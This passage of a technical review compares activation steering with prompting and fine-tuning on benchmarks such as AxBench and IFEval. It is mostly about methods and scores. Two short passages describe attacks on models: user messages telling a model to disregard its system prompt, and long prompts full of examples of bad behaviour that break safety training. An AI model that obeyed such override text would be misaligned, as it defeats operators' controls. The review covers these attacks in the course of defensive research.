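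The difference of means steered poorly, although it was among the best methods at detecting concepts. It scored 0.946 for detection at layer 20 of the smaller model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.755 for autoencoder features. A linear classifier detected concepts just as well but steered even worse. So a direction that separates texts about a topic from other texts does not necessarily make the model write about that topic.

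Later evidence counts against Wu and colleagues' suggestion that training detection and steering together may be the key to progress. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) trained a plain vector only to make the example answers more probable, and it scored 0.504 and 0.633, almost the same as ReFT-r1. A similar vector in *AxBench* had scored close to zero, so that failure probably came from the training set-up.

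### How much the ranking can bear

The concepts are mostly words and topics, because automatic feature descriptions tend to pick those up. Behaviours such as sycophancy hardly appear. Steering did about as well as prompting on personality traits in Bas and Novak's comparison, so the *AxBench* ranking may not apply to those traits. Drawing the concepts from the autoencoders' own features should have favoured the autoencoders, but only where the feature descriptions are accurate. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain part of the autoencoders' low score.

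GPT-4o-mini wrote the steering prompts and the training answers, and also graded the results. Prompting and every method trained on those answers therefore had help from a stronger model. GPT-4o-mini may also give higher scores to text that resembles its own, which would favour the methods trained to imitate it.

The relevance rating measures only whether the answer is on topic. An answer about natural selection that gets the biology wrong can still receive 2, and the benchmark has no separate test, such as MMLU, for lost ability. The judge may also make mistakes. One printed answer is entirely about picnics, laughter and sunshine, yet it is rated 0 for positive sentiment and 2 for relevance to natural selection. The previous example has the same three ratings, so these could have been copied by mistake.

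The methods were also tuned unequally. Wu and colleagues chose each steering method's strength from 14 options for each concept, but gave prompting only one attempt. However, to save computation, they chose the training settings of most steering methods by how well the methods detected concepts. Choosing the settings by how well the methods steered might have produced higher scores.

### Choosing better autoencoder features

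A feature's description is normally based on the texts that activate it, so it may reveal little about how the feature affects the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) therefore distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make the model produce those words.

To tell them apart, Arad and colleagues multiply a feature's vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear in this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly, and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. The score is the increase in

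(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

for the highest-ranked listed token, compared with an unsteered run. Computing it takes about six seconds per feature.

Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. Those with high input scores are mostly in early layers, and those with high output scores are mostly in late layers. For example, a feature in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and turning it up eventually made the model repeat "school". A feature for hair in layer 22 has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

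Arad and colleagues raised their average score on the 9-billion-parameter model from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, by keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The filter therefore multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. They describe a nearly threefold improvement because they compare the filtered results with the original *AxBench* scores of 0.191 and 0.140.

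The rest of the difference probably comes from the evaluation. Arad and colleagues used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions, and they averaged each rating over the answers before taking the harmonic mean. If one answer is rated 0, 2 and 2, and another 2, 0 and 2, both score zero in *AxBench*. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, although neither answer succeeded. The filter also removes concepts with weak features from the average, which does little to help someone who needs one of them.

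Two other papers also suggest that steering depends on how features are chosen. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that ranking features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token improved steering on three models. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour does not give the best steering, and proposes adding closely related features.

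Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions instead in *Steering LLMs?*. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features active on posts with a given tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, the features scored about as high as the LoRA had in *AxBench*. The features reached these scores with clamping, which had done badly in the original test, so better labels evidently matter more than the choice between clamping and addition.

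Prompting was still ahead, and its scores rose too, probably because a plain tag is easier to write about than a long feature description. Jørgensen and Hansen also found answers that clearly contained the concept but received 0 for it. In a small trial, students tended to grade some aspects more generously than the automatic judge did, but they did not clearly favour any method. Jørgensen and Hansen regard feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model, useful for checking what a feature means but less useful in a product.

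Autoencoders can also split activations outside the residual stream into features. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) trained them on the queries inside attention layers and optimised the features separately for each answer. They report that this matches or beats prompting on two tasks that are not in *AxBench*, planning paths through a grid and setting the intellectual level of feedback to students.

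### Training the vector on preferences

Developers usually finish an instruction-tuned model by training it on pairs of better and worse answers. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, applied this idea to steering vectors. Their method, RePS (reference-free preference steering), uses two answers to each instruction, one with the concept and one without. With the vector added, training makes the answer with the concept more probable than the other. It minimises −log σ(Δ), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and

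Δ = β · (mean log-probability per token with the concept) − (mean log-probability per token without it)

The weight β is at least 1, and is larger when the unsteered model assigns a low probability to the answer with the concept. Suppose β = 1 and the two means start at −2.0 and −1.5. Then Δ = −0.5 and the loss is about 0.97. If training changes the means to −1.0 and −2.5, Δ becomes 1.5 and the loss falls to about 0.20.

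A second term trains the same vector for suppression. Here the method removes from each activation h whatever part points along the vector w:

h′ = h − max(h·w, 0) / ‖w‖² · w

With h = (3, 4) and w = (2, 0), h·w is 6 and ‖w‖² is 4, so the method subtracts 1.5w and leaves (0, 4). An activation of (−3, 4) does not change, because it already points away from the concept. In this condition, training favours the answer without the concept.

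An earlier preference method, BiPO, penalises answers that the original model was unlikely to give. This conflicts with the purpose of steering, which is to produce such answers, for example a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. BiPO scored 0.173 and 0.217 at layer 20, while a RePS vector scored 0.606 and 0.892.

The preference objective accounts for less than half of the improvement over ReFT-r1. The same paper also reports results for a vector trained with the older objective, which only makes the example answers more probable, but with the steering strength varied at random during training and a wider search for good settings. That vector scored 0.568 and 0.788 on the two models, about 60 per cent of the way from ReFT-r1 to RePS in each case.

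The group also tested two newer and larger models, Gemma-3 12B and 27B, on 100 concepts with answers of up to 768 tokens. All three trained methods in the table use RePS, and the Gemma-2 scores are for layer 20.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
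| LoReFT | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

The concepts and answer lengths differ, so scores for the two generations are not directly comparable. But the vector reached 82 or 83 per cent of the prompting score on every model in the table, so steering did not fall further behind prompting as models grew, at least up to 27 billion parameters. Results varied more at other layers. The vector beat prompting at layer 10 of the 2-billion-parameter model but reached only 58 per cent of the prompting score at layer 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model.

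LoRA and LoReFT beat prompting on the smallest model but scored below the simple vector on the other three, although fine-tuning had outranked nearly all steering in the first results. Wu and colleagues suspect that a more thorough search for training settings would help LoRA and LoReFT. The preference objective's advantage nearly disappeared on the Gemma-3 models, where the vector trained the older way scored 1.219 and 1.228.

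### Writing a vector from a description

RePS still needs new examples and a new training run for every concept, whereas a prompt needs only a sentence. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a hypernetwork, a network whose output configures another network, to produce the vector from a description of the concept. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the Gemma model with some of the last layers removed. It takes the description as input and also uses cross-attention to draw on the activations of the model it will steer, as that model processes the user's question. HyperSteer then adds the resulting vector at layer 20.

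The hypernetwork learns from example answers for about 16,000 *AxBench* concepts, while the steered model's weights stay frozen. *AxBench* had already tested a simpler version, in which a network learned to predict ReFT-r1 vectors from descriptions. That network's vectors scored 0.415 and 0.466 on unseen concepts.

For concepts in its training set, tested with new questions, HyperSteer scored 0.742 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.091 on the 9-billion-parameter model, slightly above prompting at 0.731 and 1.075. For concepts outside the training set, it scored 0.608 and 0.934, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. Sun and colleagues' claim that HyperSteer performs on a par with prompting therefore holds only for concepts in the training set. For the other concepts, HyperSteer still did about as well from a description alone as RePS vectors trained separately for each concept. Its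 scores on these concepts rose steadily as the number of training concepts multiplied, so a larger collection might narrow the gap with prompting further.

The hypernetwork did much worse on unfamiliar concepts without access to the user's question, scoring only 0.373 and 0.633. A fixed vector also ignores the question, so it pushes an answer about tax law and an answer about cooking in exactly the same direction. HyperSteer avoids this by reading both the request and the question, much as a prompted model does. This makes steering less simple, because the operator has to train and run a second large network. In May 2026, Heyman and Vandeputte outscored prompting on both models, with 0.871 and 1.120, by training steering to copy what a prompt does inside the model.

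### Where a vector has an advantage

Steering saves little at run time. Wu's *On representation steering* gives figures for a model with 7 billion parameters. In a context of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token steering prompt adds about 2.5 per cent to the memory that the model uses to keep track of the context. A steering vector adds about 0.02 per cent, and a rank-8 LoRA about 0.39 per cent. The prompt's share falls to about 0.6 per cent at 16,384 tokens. An operator can avoid the LoRA's run-time overhead by merging it into the weights, though this is impractical for a service that switches between many LoRAs.

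Wu considers resistance to manipulation a better argument for steering than low cost. An operator may want to keep something out of a model's answers while users try to put it back in. In the RePS experiments on suppression, prompting did better when users made no such attempt. These tests reverse the concept rating, so an answer that leaves the concept out earns a 2. On Gemma-3 12B and 27B, a system prompt that forbade the concept scored 1.297 and 1.258, while a RePS vector with a negative strength scored 1.035 and 1.031.

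The group then tested 20 rule-like concepts, such as including a telephone number, with user messages that told the model to disregard its system prompt. The vector scored 0.870 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.734 on the 27-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.427 and 0.275 for the system prompt. Repeating the system prompt's instruction after the user's message made the instruction even less effective. The models that followed instructions best were also the easiest to make disregard earlier ones, whereas a user's text cannot turn off a vector. On the two smaller models, the vector's advantage depended on the layer. At layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.557, below the system prompt's 0.774.

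## Steering that copies what a prompt does inside the model

A prompt also works by changing activations, because attention carries information from the instruction into each token of the reply. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how the reply's activations differ with and without the instruction, and trained steering to reproduce that difference. Their method matched or beat prompting on personality traits and on AxBench, but did less well on instructions about format.

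### Measuring a prompt's effect

Heyman and Vandeputte first had a model answer a question with an instruction in the prompt, for example to flatter the user. They then ran the same reply through the model again, word for word, after the question alone. At a given layer, the prompt's effect on the i-th token of the reply is

Δᵢ = (activation with the instruction) − (activation without it)

If a token's activation is (4, 5) with the instruction and (4, 1) without it, the instruction's effect is the difference, (0, 4). The length of this vector, 4, measures how strongly the instruction changes that token's activation.

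When a prompt made Llama-3.2-3B sycophantic, its effect on the model's internal representations was strong at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery, but close to zero on other tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte saw much the same pattern with other traits and models. Ordinary steering, by contrast, adds the same vector at the same strength to every token.

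The effect also varied by layer. Some layers added almost nothing beyond the first few tokens of the question, while others added a push across much of the text. Earlier work on persona vectors had found the best single layer for steering by trial. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, that layer was the last one where the prompt made a large contribution, or the one just after it. The prompt has made most of its contribution by then, which may be why adding a single vector there works.

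### A push that depends on the token

The new method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), rests on two simplifying assumptions. One is that the prompt's effect at a layer always lies along a single direction. The other is that its strength at a token depends only on that token's own activation. The second assumption is plausible because a reply token receives the instruction only through attention, and attention weights come from multiplying the token's query with the instruction's keys. A small classifier, or probe, can do a similar multiplication:

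h′ = h + α · ReLU(h·w + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, w and b are the probe's trained parameters, and α is the overall strength the operator sets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the probe can reduce the push to zero but cannot reverse it.

Suppose w = (1, −1), b = −1, z = (0, 2) and α = 1. For a token with activation (4, 1), the probe gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the method adds 2 × (0, 2) and the activation becomes (4, 5). For a token with activation (1, 2), the probe gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so the activation stays the same. Steering with a constant vector would have added (0, 2) to both.

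PSR can steer one layer or all layers, with a separate direction and probe for each layer. Its main training objective is to minimise the squared difference between the steered and prompted activations. The one-layer version does this at the steered layer and every later one, while the all-layer version does it across the whole model at once. Heyman and Vandeputte also tried the more usual objective, which only makes the prompted reply more probable, without constraining the activations.

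During training, they set α to a judge's score for how strongly the reply shows the trait. A reply that shows the trait weakly therefore gets weaker steering, and the probe only has to learn where to steer. They also penalize the probe if its outputs over a whole reply add up to less than 1. Without this penalty, ReLU could return zero everywhere, and training would have no signal to correct that.

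### Results on personality traits

The first test used the persona-vector procedure on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For each trait, Heyman and Vandeputte combined five instructions with 20 questions and generated ten replies to each combination, which gave 1,000 training replies. They discarded any that scored below half the maximum for the trait or for coherence, and tested the steered models on 20 new questions. Because steering makes replies less coherent, they compared trait scores at the value of α where steered replies were as coherent as prompted ones. In the table, "trained" means trained to copy the prompted activations, and scores are out of 100.

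| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

All-layer PSR beat the prompt on every model, though only by about a point on the two Llama models. The difference of means scored less than half as much as the prompt on every model. It did better when Heyman and Vandeputte allowed coherence to fall to 80, reaching 74.8 on Qwen, so its low scores are partly due to how much it reduces coherence.

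Varying the steering strength contributes less to the improvement than the analysis of prompts might suggest. It raised the score by 9 to 25 points when a single layer was steered, but changed it by −3.3, 5.1 and 0.3 points on the three models when all layers were steered. Most of the gain over the difference of means comes from training to copy the prompt and steering every layer. However, constant vectors at all layers were more prone to oversteering, in which a higher α lowers both the trait score and coherence.

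Another measurement helps explain why constant vectors do so well. Heyman and Vandeputte took the difference between steering's effect and the prompt's effect on an activation, and divided its length by the length of the prompt's effect. If the prompt changes an activation by (3, 4) and steering changes it by (3, 1), the difference is (0, 3) and the relative error is 3/5 = 0.6. An unsteered model has an error of 1. Methods that steer one layer had errors above 1 at that layer, so the activations there were further from the prompted ones than they would have been without steering. In later layers the error fell below 1, and a constant vector's effect began to be strong and weak on the same tokens as the prompt's, apparently because those layers redistribute the effect across tokens.

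In the sycophancy test on Llama-3.2-3B, all-layer PSR matched the prompt's activations from layer 10 onwards more closely than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did. But PSR and the constant all-layer method reached similar activations with quite different vectors, so closely matching the prompt's effect doesn't show how the prompt produces it in any one layer.

The comparison somewhat favours steering because the operator can adjust α, a setting the prompts lacked, and because the method learned only from replies that the judges had approved. Prompting would also score higher if someone sampled several replies and kept the best.

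### Topics in AxBench

All-layer PSR beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 1.120 on the 9-billion-parameter one. Its advantage came from including the concept more often or more clearly. On the smaller model, the concept rating rose from 0.719 with prompting to 1.064, while relevance to the question fell from 1.760 to 1.427. On the larger model, the concept rating rose from 1.055 to 1.202 and relevance fell from 1.858 to 1.743. Constant vectors trained the same way at all layers scored 0.783 and 1.053, above prompting on the smaller model and slightly below it on the larger one.

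A stronger model wrote AxBench's training answers, so PSR learned how an instruction changes Gemma's activations while Gemma processes that model's answers. Some of PSR's lead over the answers Gemma writes when prompted may come from the quality of those training answers.

### Why format instructions are harder

Format is a stricter test because a program can check it. The IFEval benchmark does this with 541 prompts and 25 kinds of instruction, such as writing in lower case, avoiding commas or replying in JSON, a structured data format. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built steering vectors for these instructions. Each vector is the difference between the mean activations at the last token of the request with and without the instruction. They raised each activation to the average level found along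 that direction when the instruction is present, so the amount added varies. If that level is 5 and an activation is at 2, they add 3.

When the instruction was not in the text, models followed it about 10 per cent of the time, mostly by accident. Steering raised this to about 30 per cent. It worked well for instructions to write in lower case but poorly for instructions to end with a particular sentence, because that sentence changes from one request to the next and an average over many requests cannot specify which one to write.

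The steering vector for the instruction "do not use this word" made the model more likely to use the word, much as image models draw objects that a prompt says to leave out. Stolfo and colleagues solved this by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it.

Length was easier to control by degrees. In one example, a film plot shrank from 324 words without steering to 203 at a strength of 10, 81 at 20 and 23 at 40. The vector represents brevity in general rather than a specific length, but at a strength of 20 it still helped Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, stay within the prompt's limits, which ranged from one to five sentences.

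Heyman and Vandeputte applied PSR to 12 kinds of format instruction and 14 instructions to answer in a given language. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the instruction, averaged over the kinds of instruction. They trained the constant vector and PSR only to make successful replies more probable, and kept α at 1.

| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
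|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Stolfo and colleagues' method, rerun | 29.0 | 39.1 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| PSR, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompt and one-layer PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

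Varying the strength by token made far more difference here than it did for personality traits. On Gemma-2-9B, steering one layer with a constant vector achieved almost nothing, while one-layer PSR reached 66.1 per cent. This is plausible because flattery can affect a whole reply, while a format often depends on a few particular tokens. Even so, the best steering alone did much worse than prompting on Gemma-2-9B, which followed prompts better than the other models did.

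Training to copy the prompt's activations usually worked less well than training only for the right output. With one-layer PSR on Gemma-2-9B, copying gave 47.5 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for training on the output alone. For several kinds of instruction, the gap between steered and prompted activations hardly shrank during training, which suggests that the prompt's effect does not lie along one direction. A JSON reply, for instance, needs brackets, quotation marks, colons and commas at different points. Each requires a different change to the next token, but PSR can only vary how strongly it pushes in a single direction. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest using several directions at once.

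Instructions with a variable part add to the difficulty. This test treats "write two sections" and "write three sections" as the same kind of instruction, so they share one vector, which doesn't specify the number. When the five kinds with a variable part were excluded, all-layer PSR beat the prompt on three of the four models. On Gemma-2-9B the prompt still led by 85.4 to 78.7 per cent, about half the previous gap.

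Fixed instructions can be difficult for steering too. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five: lower case, a single sentence, no commas, a question at the end, and the closing words "Hope this helps!" Prompting beat every steering method tested on instruction following, in all three models. The benchmark also includes tasks in which a model must decide whether to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method made the correct first decision slightly more often than prompting (42.0 against 40.5 per cent), but succeeded less often in the next step (16.25 against 24.5 per cent).

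### Why successful prompts make good training data

A steering vector can come from a prompt that requests a behaviour or from text that already shows it. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared these sources on three instruction-tuned models. Their 20 targets included topics such as cats and coffee, as well as styles, refusal and nonsense. They applied the vectors the same way each time and changed only the text and token positions they took the activations from.

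Vectors taken at the last token of a prompt, just before the reply begins, worked best, succeeding 47.6 per cent of the time on average. Vectors averaged over a prompt and its answer together succeeded 42.6 per cent of the time. Vectors taken from answers alone succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time, although those answers clearly showed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful activations occur when the model is about to produce a behaviour, and that activations recorded afterwards mostly reflect what the text already contains.

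Heyman and Vandeputte measure a prompt's effect by running the model on the same reply with and without the instruction, then subtracting one run's internal representations from the other's. Because the reply is the same in both runs, the subtraction removes much of the effect of its wording and keeps what the instruction adds. Persona vectors come from two different sets of replies, so they also reflect differences in wording.

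Training only on successful replies may also make the model more consistent than the prompt that produced them, because the prompt sometimes fails. The prompt scored low on Qwen2.5-7B, so such an improvement was possible there. But training can't start until at least some prompts work, unless another model supplies the answers, as in AxBench. This kind of steering is therefore unlikely to produce behaviours that no prompt can, which Turner and colleagues hoped steering would do.

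### Steering on top of a prompt

Adding one-layer PSR to the prompt raised accuracy on all four models in the format test, by 7 to 24 points. On Gemma-2-9B, accuracy rose from 85.7 per cent with the prompt alone to 93.1 per cent. Coherence barely changed on that model, but on Mistral-7B it fell from 81.5 to 75.5. The prompt can supply details that a vector lacks, such as the number of sections, while steering makes the model less likely to ignore the instruction.

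Steering methods other than PSR can also help when combined with a prompt. Constant vectors at all layers, trained to copy the prompt's effect, reached 93.6 per cent on Gemma-2-9B when used together with the prompt. Stolfo and colleagues also found that their vectors helped when the instruction was already in the text, though the improvement was clear in only two of four models.

Steering can also amplify the instruction in a prompt. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, multiply the attention keys of the instruction's tokens so that the reply draws more heavily on them. Too much emphasis on the instruction can make answers less accurate. In their tests on school mathematics problems with a required answer format, an earlier method of emphasising instructions produced the right format 98.8 per cent of the time, but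 the share of correct answers fell from 82.7 to 38.0 per cent.

Kang and Kim therefore check each token before the model outputs it. They accept the steered model's first choice only if the unsteered model gives it at least a set fraction of the probability it gives its own first choice. For example, if the fraction is one half and the unsteered model gives its own first choice a probability of 0.4, it must give the steered model's choice at least 0.2. If the token fails, they halve the number of steered layers and try again. If nothing passes, they use the unsteered model's output.

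With this check, the format was right on 99.1 per cent of the mathematics problems, and correct answers rose to 86.9 per cent. Adding worked examples to the prompt did about as well, with 98.9 per cent for format and 87.1 per cent for correct answers. On IFEval, the share of prompts with every instruction followed rose from 73.5 to 78.8 per cent. The method slowed generation by about 16 per cent.

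### Replacing a prompt token with a steered one

PSR pushes throughout the reply, but a prompt acts only from the beginning of the text. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked whether a short push at the start could do the same. They proved that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token can affect an attention head (one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer) in exactly the same way as adding one token to the prompt.

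Suppose the last token of a question has weight 1 and value 2, and the tokens before it have a total weight of 3 and value 0. Adding a prompt token with weight 1 and value 6 makes the head's weighted average (0 + 2 + 6)/5 = 1.6. Changing the last token to weight 2 and value 4 instead of adding the prompt token gives the same average, (0 + 8)/5 = 1.6.

The proof covers one layer and holds the other activations fixed, so it does not show that a steered model and a prompted one will write the same text. The match is also harder to maintain for longer prompts. Still, the proof gave Zhu and Zhu a reason to try steering only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there, with ordinary difference-of-means vectors. On four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, this often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, with less loss on tests of general ability.

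The effect could last well beyond the steered tokens. In one task, the model had to reason through a mathematics problem and then give its final answer in plain text, without the box that models usually put around it. Steering at the start still influenced the answer at the end, and gave better control than prompting. Prompting worked well when the model was told to use a box. Zhu and Zhu suggest that prompts are weaker when they go against a model's usual behavior. Steering also gave better control over safety, while prompting performed well on sentiment and politeness.

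### Prompts as evidence, steering as a change in prior belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both methods with a single formula. In Bayesian statistics, a belief combines a prior, held before seeing any evidence, with the evidence itself. Here "belief" means the probability the model assigns to answers that fit a certain persona. Examples in the prompt act as evidence, and steering shifts the prior:

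log(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα + γNᵏ

In this formula, p is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and α is the steering strength. The other four numbers are fitted to the model's behaviour. The exponent k is below 1, so each new example adds less than the one before.

Take b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and k = 0.5. With 16 examples and no steering, the right-hand side is −6 + 4 = −2, which corresponds to a probability of 12 per cent. A steering strength of 1 raises the probability to 50 per cent, and a strength of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach 50 per cent. A strength of 1 reduces that to 16, and a strength of −1 raises it to 64.

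Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. Each prompt contained up to 128 example exchanges, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether the model would make a certain statement. At steering strengths not used to fit the formula, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted well how many examples would make the model adopt a persona. This matters for safety because users can break a model's safety training by filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. Steering in the opposite direction should raise the number of examples they need.

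The formula also shows one reason why steering strength is hard to calibrate. Equal steps in α change the log-odds, the left-hand side of the formula, by equal amounts, but they change the probability by unequal amounts. A small step changes the probability a lot when it is near 50 per cent and hardly at all when it is near 0 or 100, so the same α can have a weak effect after one prompt and a decisive effect after another.

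The fit holds only within a limited range of strengths, beyond which behaviour no longer changes steadily. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The experiments used yes-or-no concepts and short answers, so they could not detect the uneven push along a reply that Heyman and Vandeputte measured. The formula also assumes that steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every input. This suits a constant vector but not PSR, whose push depends on the activations that the input produces.

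## Adding a topic to text and taking toxicity out

AxBench compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering at adding a topic, and the LinEAS experiments compared them at reducing toxicity, but the two used different models and measures. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, applied the same five methods to both tasks. Steering did better at removing toxicity. Prompting and fine-tuning did better at adding a topic, where steering barely affected instruction-tuned models. The group includes developers of Activation Transport, one of the steering methods that did poorly, so they are unlikely to be biased against steering.

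### The same methods on both tasks

The experiments used the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models: Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3-3B. The 60 topics were ten categories, such as vegetables and sports, and five members of each, such as carrot and golf. For each topic, another language model wrote 400 sentences, some stating facts and some telling very short stories.

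A rank-2 LoRA was trained to generate these sentences. Three steering methods (contrastive activation addition, ITI and Linear-AcT) compared the model's activations on these sentences with its activations on sentences about other topics. Prompting used only a short instruction, such as telling the model that it is an expert on carrots. The models then responded to requests that mention no topic, such as "Tell a myth" or "Describe a sound". They generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each combination of topic, method and model.

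To remove toxicity, the steering methods used the differences between 356 highly toxic texts and 379 harmless ones. The LoRA was instead trained on 455 texts with a toxic opening and a harmless continuation, because it had to learn how to respond to provocation. Prompting used ten fixed instructions from earlier work, including one to write like a caring friend. The test prompts came from TET, the collection written to provoke toxic text.

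A larger language model, OLMo2-32B, served as the judge and rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for success at the task, fluency and fit with the request. AxBench merges three such ratings into one score. Macocco and colleagues kept them separate, which shows how much fluency or fit a method loses when it succeeds at the task. They also rated 1,200 of the topic continuations themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings matched the judge's in about 84 per cent of cases for the topic and 85 per cent for fluency, but in only 69 per cent for fit with the request. Many of the mismatches had the same cause. When asked to explain a belief, for example, a model would define the word "belief", and the judge gave full marks where people gave half. People and the judge agreed on 86 per cent of 200 answers to the toxicity prompts.

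### Results on the two tasks

Steering could add the topic to a base model's text, but the text then became much less fluent and often ignored the request. Contrastive activation addition offered the best compromise of the three steering methods. Prompting and the LoRA were better at including the topic and kept the text more fluent. As a side effect, the LoRA copied the ornate style of its training sentences. When asked for a myth, the smallest Qwen model with the carrot LoRA wrote of a carrot's "secret tapestry of nutrient".

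On instruction-tuned models, steered answers were mostly indistinguishable from unsteered ones. They were fluent and followed the request only because steering had changed them so little.

The ranking reversed for toxicity, which all three steering methods reduced more than prompting or the LoRA did, often by a wide margin. On this task, steering also had at least a mild effect on the instruction-tuned models.

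Steering became less effective as the Qwen models grew, while prompting improved. The LoRA improved from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, then got worse at 14 billion. In their summarisation tests, however, Braun and colleagues tried a range of steering strengths on every model and found that steering gave more control over larger models. Macocco and colleagues describe a search for good LoRA settings but not for a good steering strength, and a strength that suits a small model may be too weak for a large one.

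### When a repeated word counts as success

When Linear-AcT steered SmolLM3-3B towards carrots, the model repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". A measure that only detects carrots would count this as a success. Even the judge was told to ignore grammar and logic when rating the topic's presence, although it was also told to give full marks only for natural use. Other kinds of steering can produce similar loops. In *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a small test of steering with autoencoder features, a Llama model steered towards creativity answered a request for a story with "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas" and continued in the same way.

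A separate rating for fluency catches such text, but running a large judge on hundreds of thousands of continuations is expensive. Many steering papers rely on perplexity instead. A second model reads the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Predictable text therefore has low perplexity. Suppose a fluent sentence has 20 words, each with a probability of 0.1, which gives a perplexity of 10. Now suppose a text repeats a phrase of four different words five times. The first four words may be hard to predict, with a probability of 0.05 each, but once the loop is obvious the other 16 might each have a probability of 0.9. The perplexity is then about 2, so the loop scores far better than the sentence. The share of distinct words, which linguists call the type-token ratio, does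 reveal the repetition, because it is only 4/20 = 0.2 for the loop.

Macocco and colleagues publish five continuations that show the same problem. In the table, similarity to "carrot" is an automatic score of how close each text is to the topic, and the last column is a count from the printed texts.

| Continuation | Perplexity | Similarity to "carrot" | Share of distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
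| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.29 | 0.600 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.542 | 0.58 |
| A fact about London's population | 14.41 | −0.001 | 1.00 |
| The start of a story about a rabbit | 17.47 | 0.224 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.699 | 0.86 |

The loop has the lowest perplexity of the five and scores higher for the topic than the two informative sentences. A correct question has the highest perplexity, partly because it is short and gives the second model little context, and partly because carrots are rarely described as having a sound.

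Across 48 combinations of model and method, the judge's fluency rating had a correlation of zero with perplexity and 0.81 with the share of distinct words. Perplexity fails here because loops lower it and original writing raises it. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) also reports surprisingly low perplexity for looping text. The correlations compare averages over many texts, so they are weak evidence of how well either measure would work on a single answer. The share of distinct words detects only repetition, so a list of random words would get a perfect score. Macocco and colleagues warn that it may miss subtler damage from future methods.

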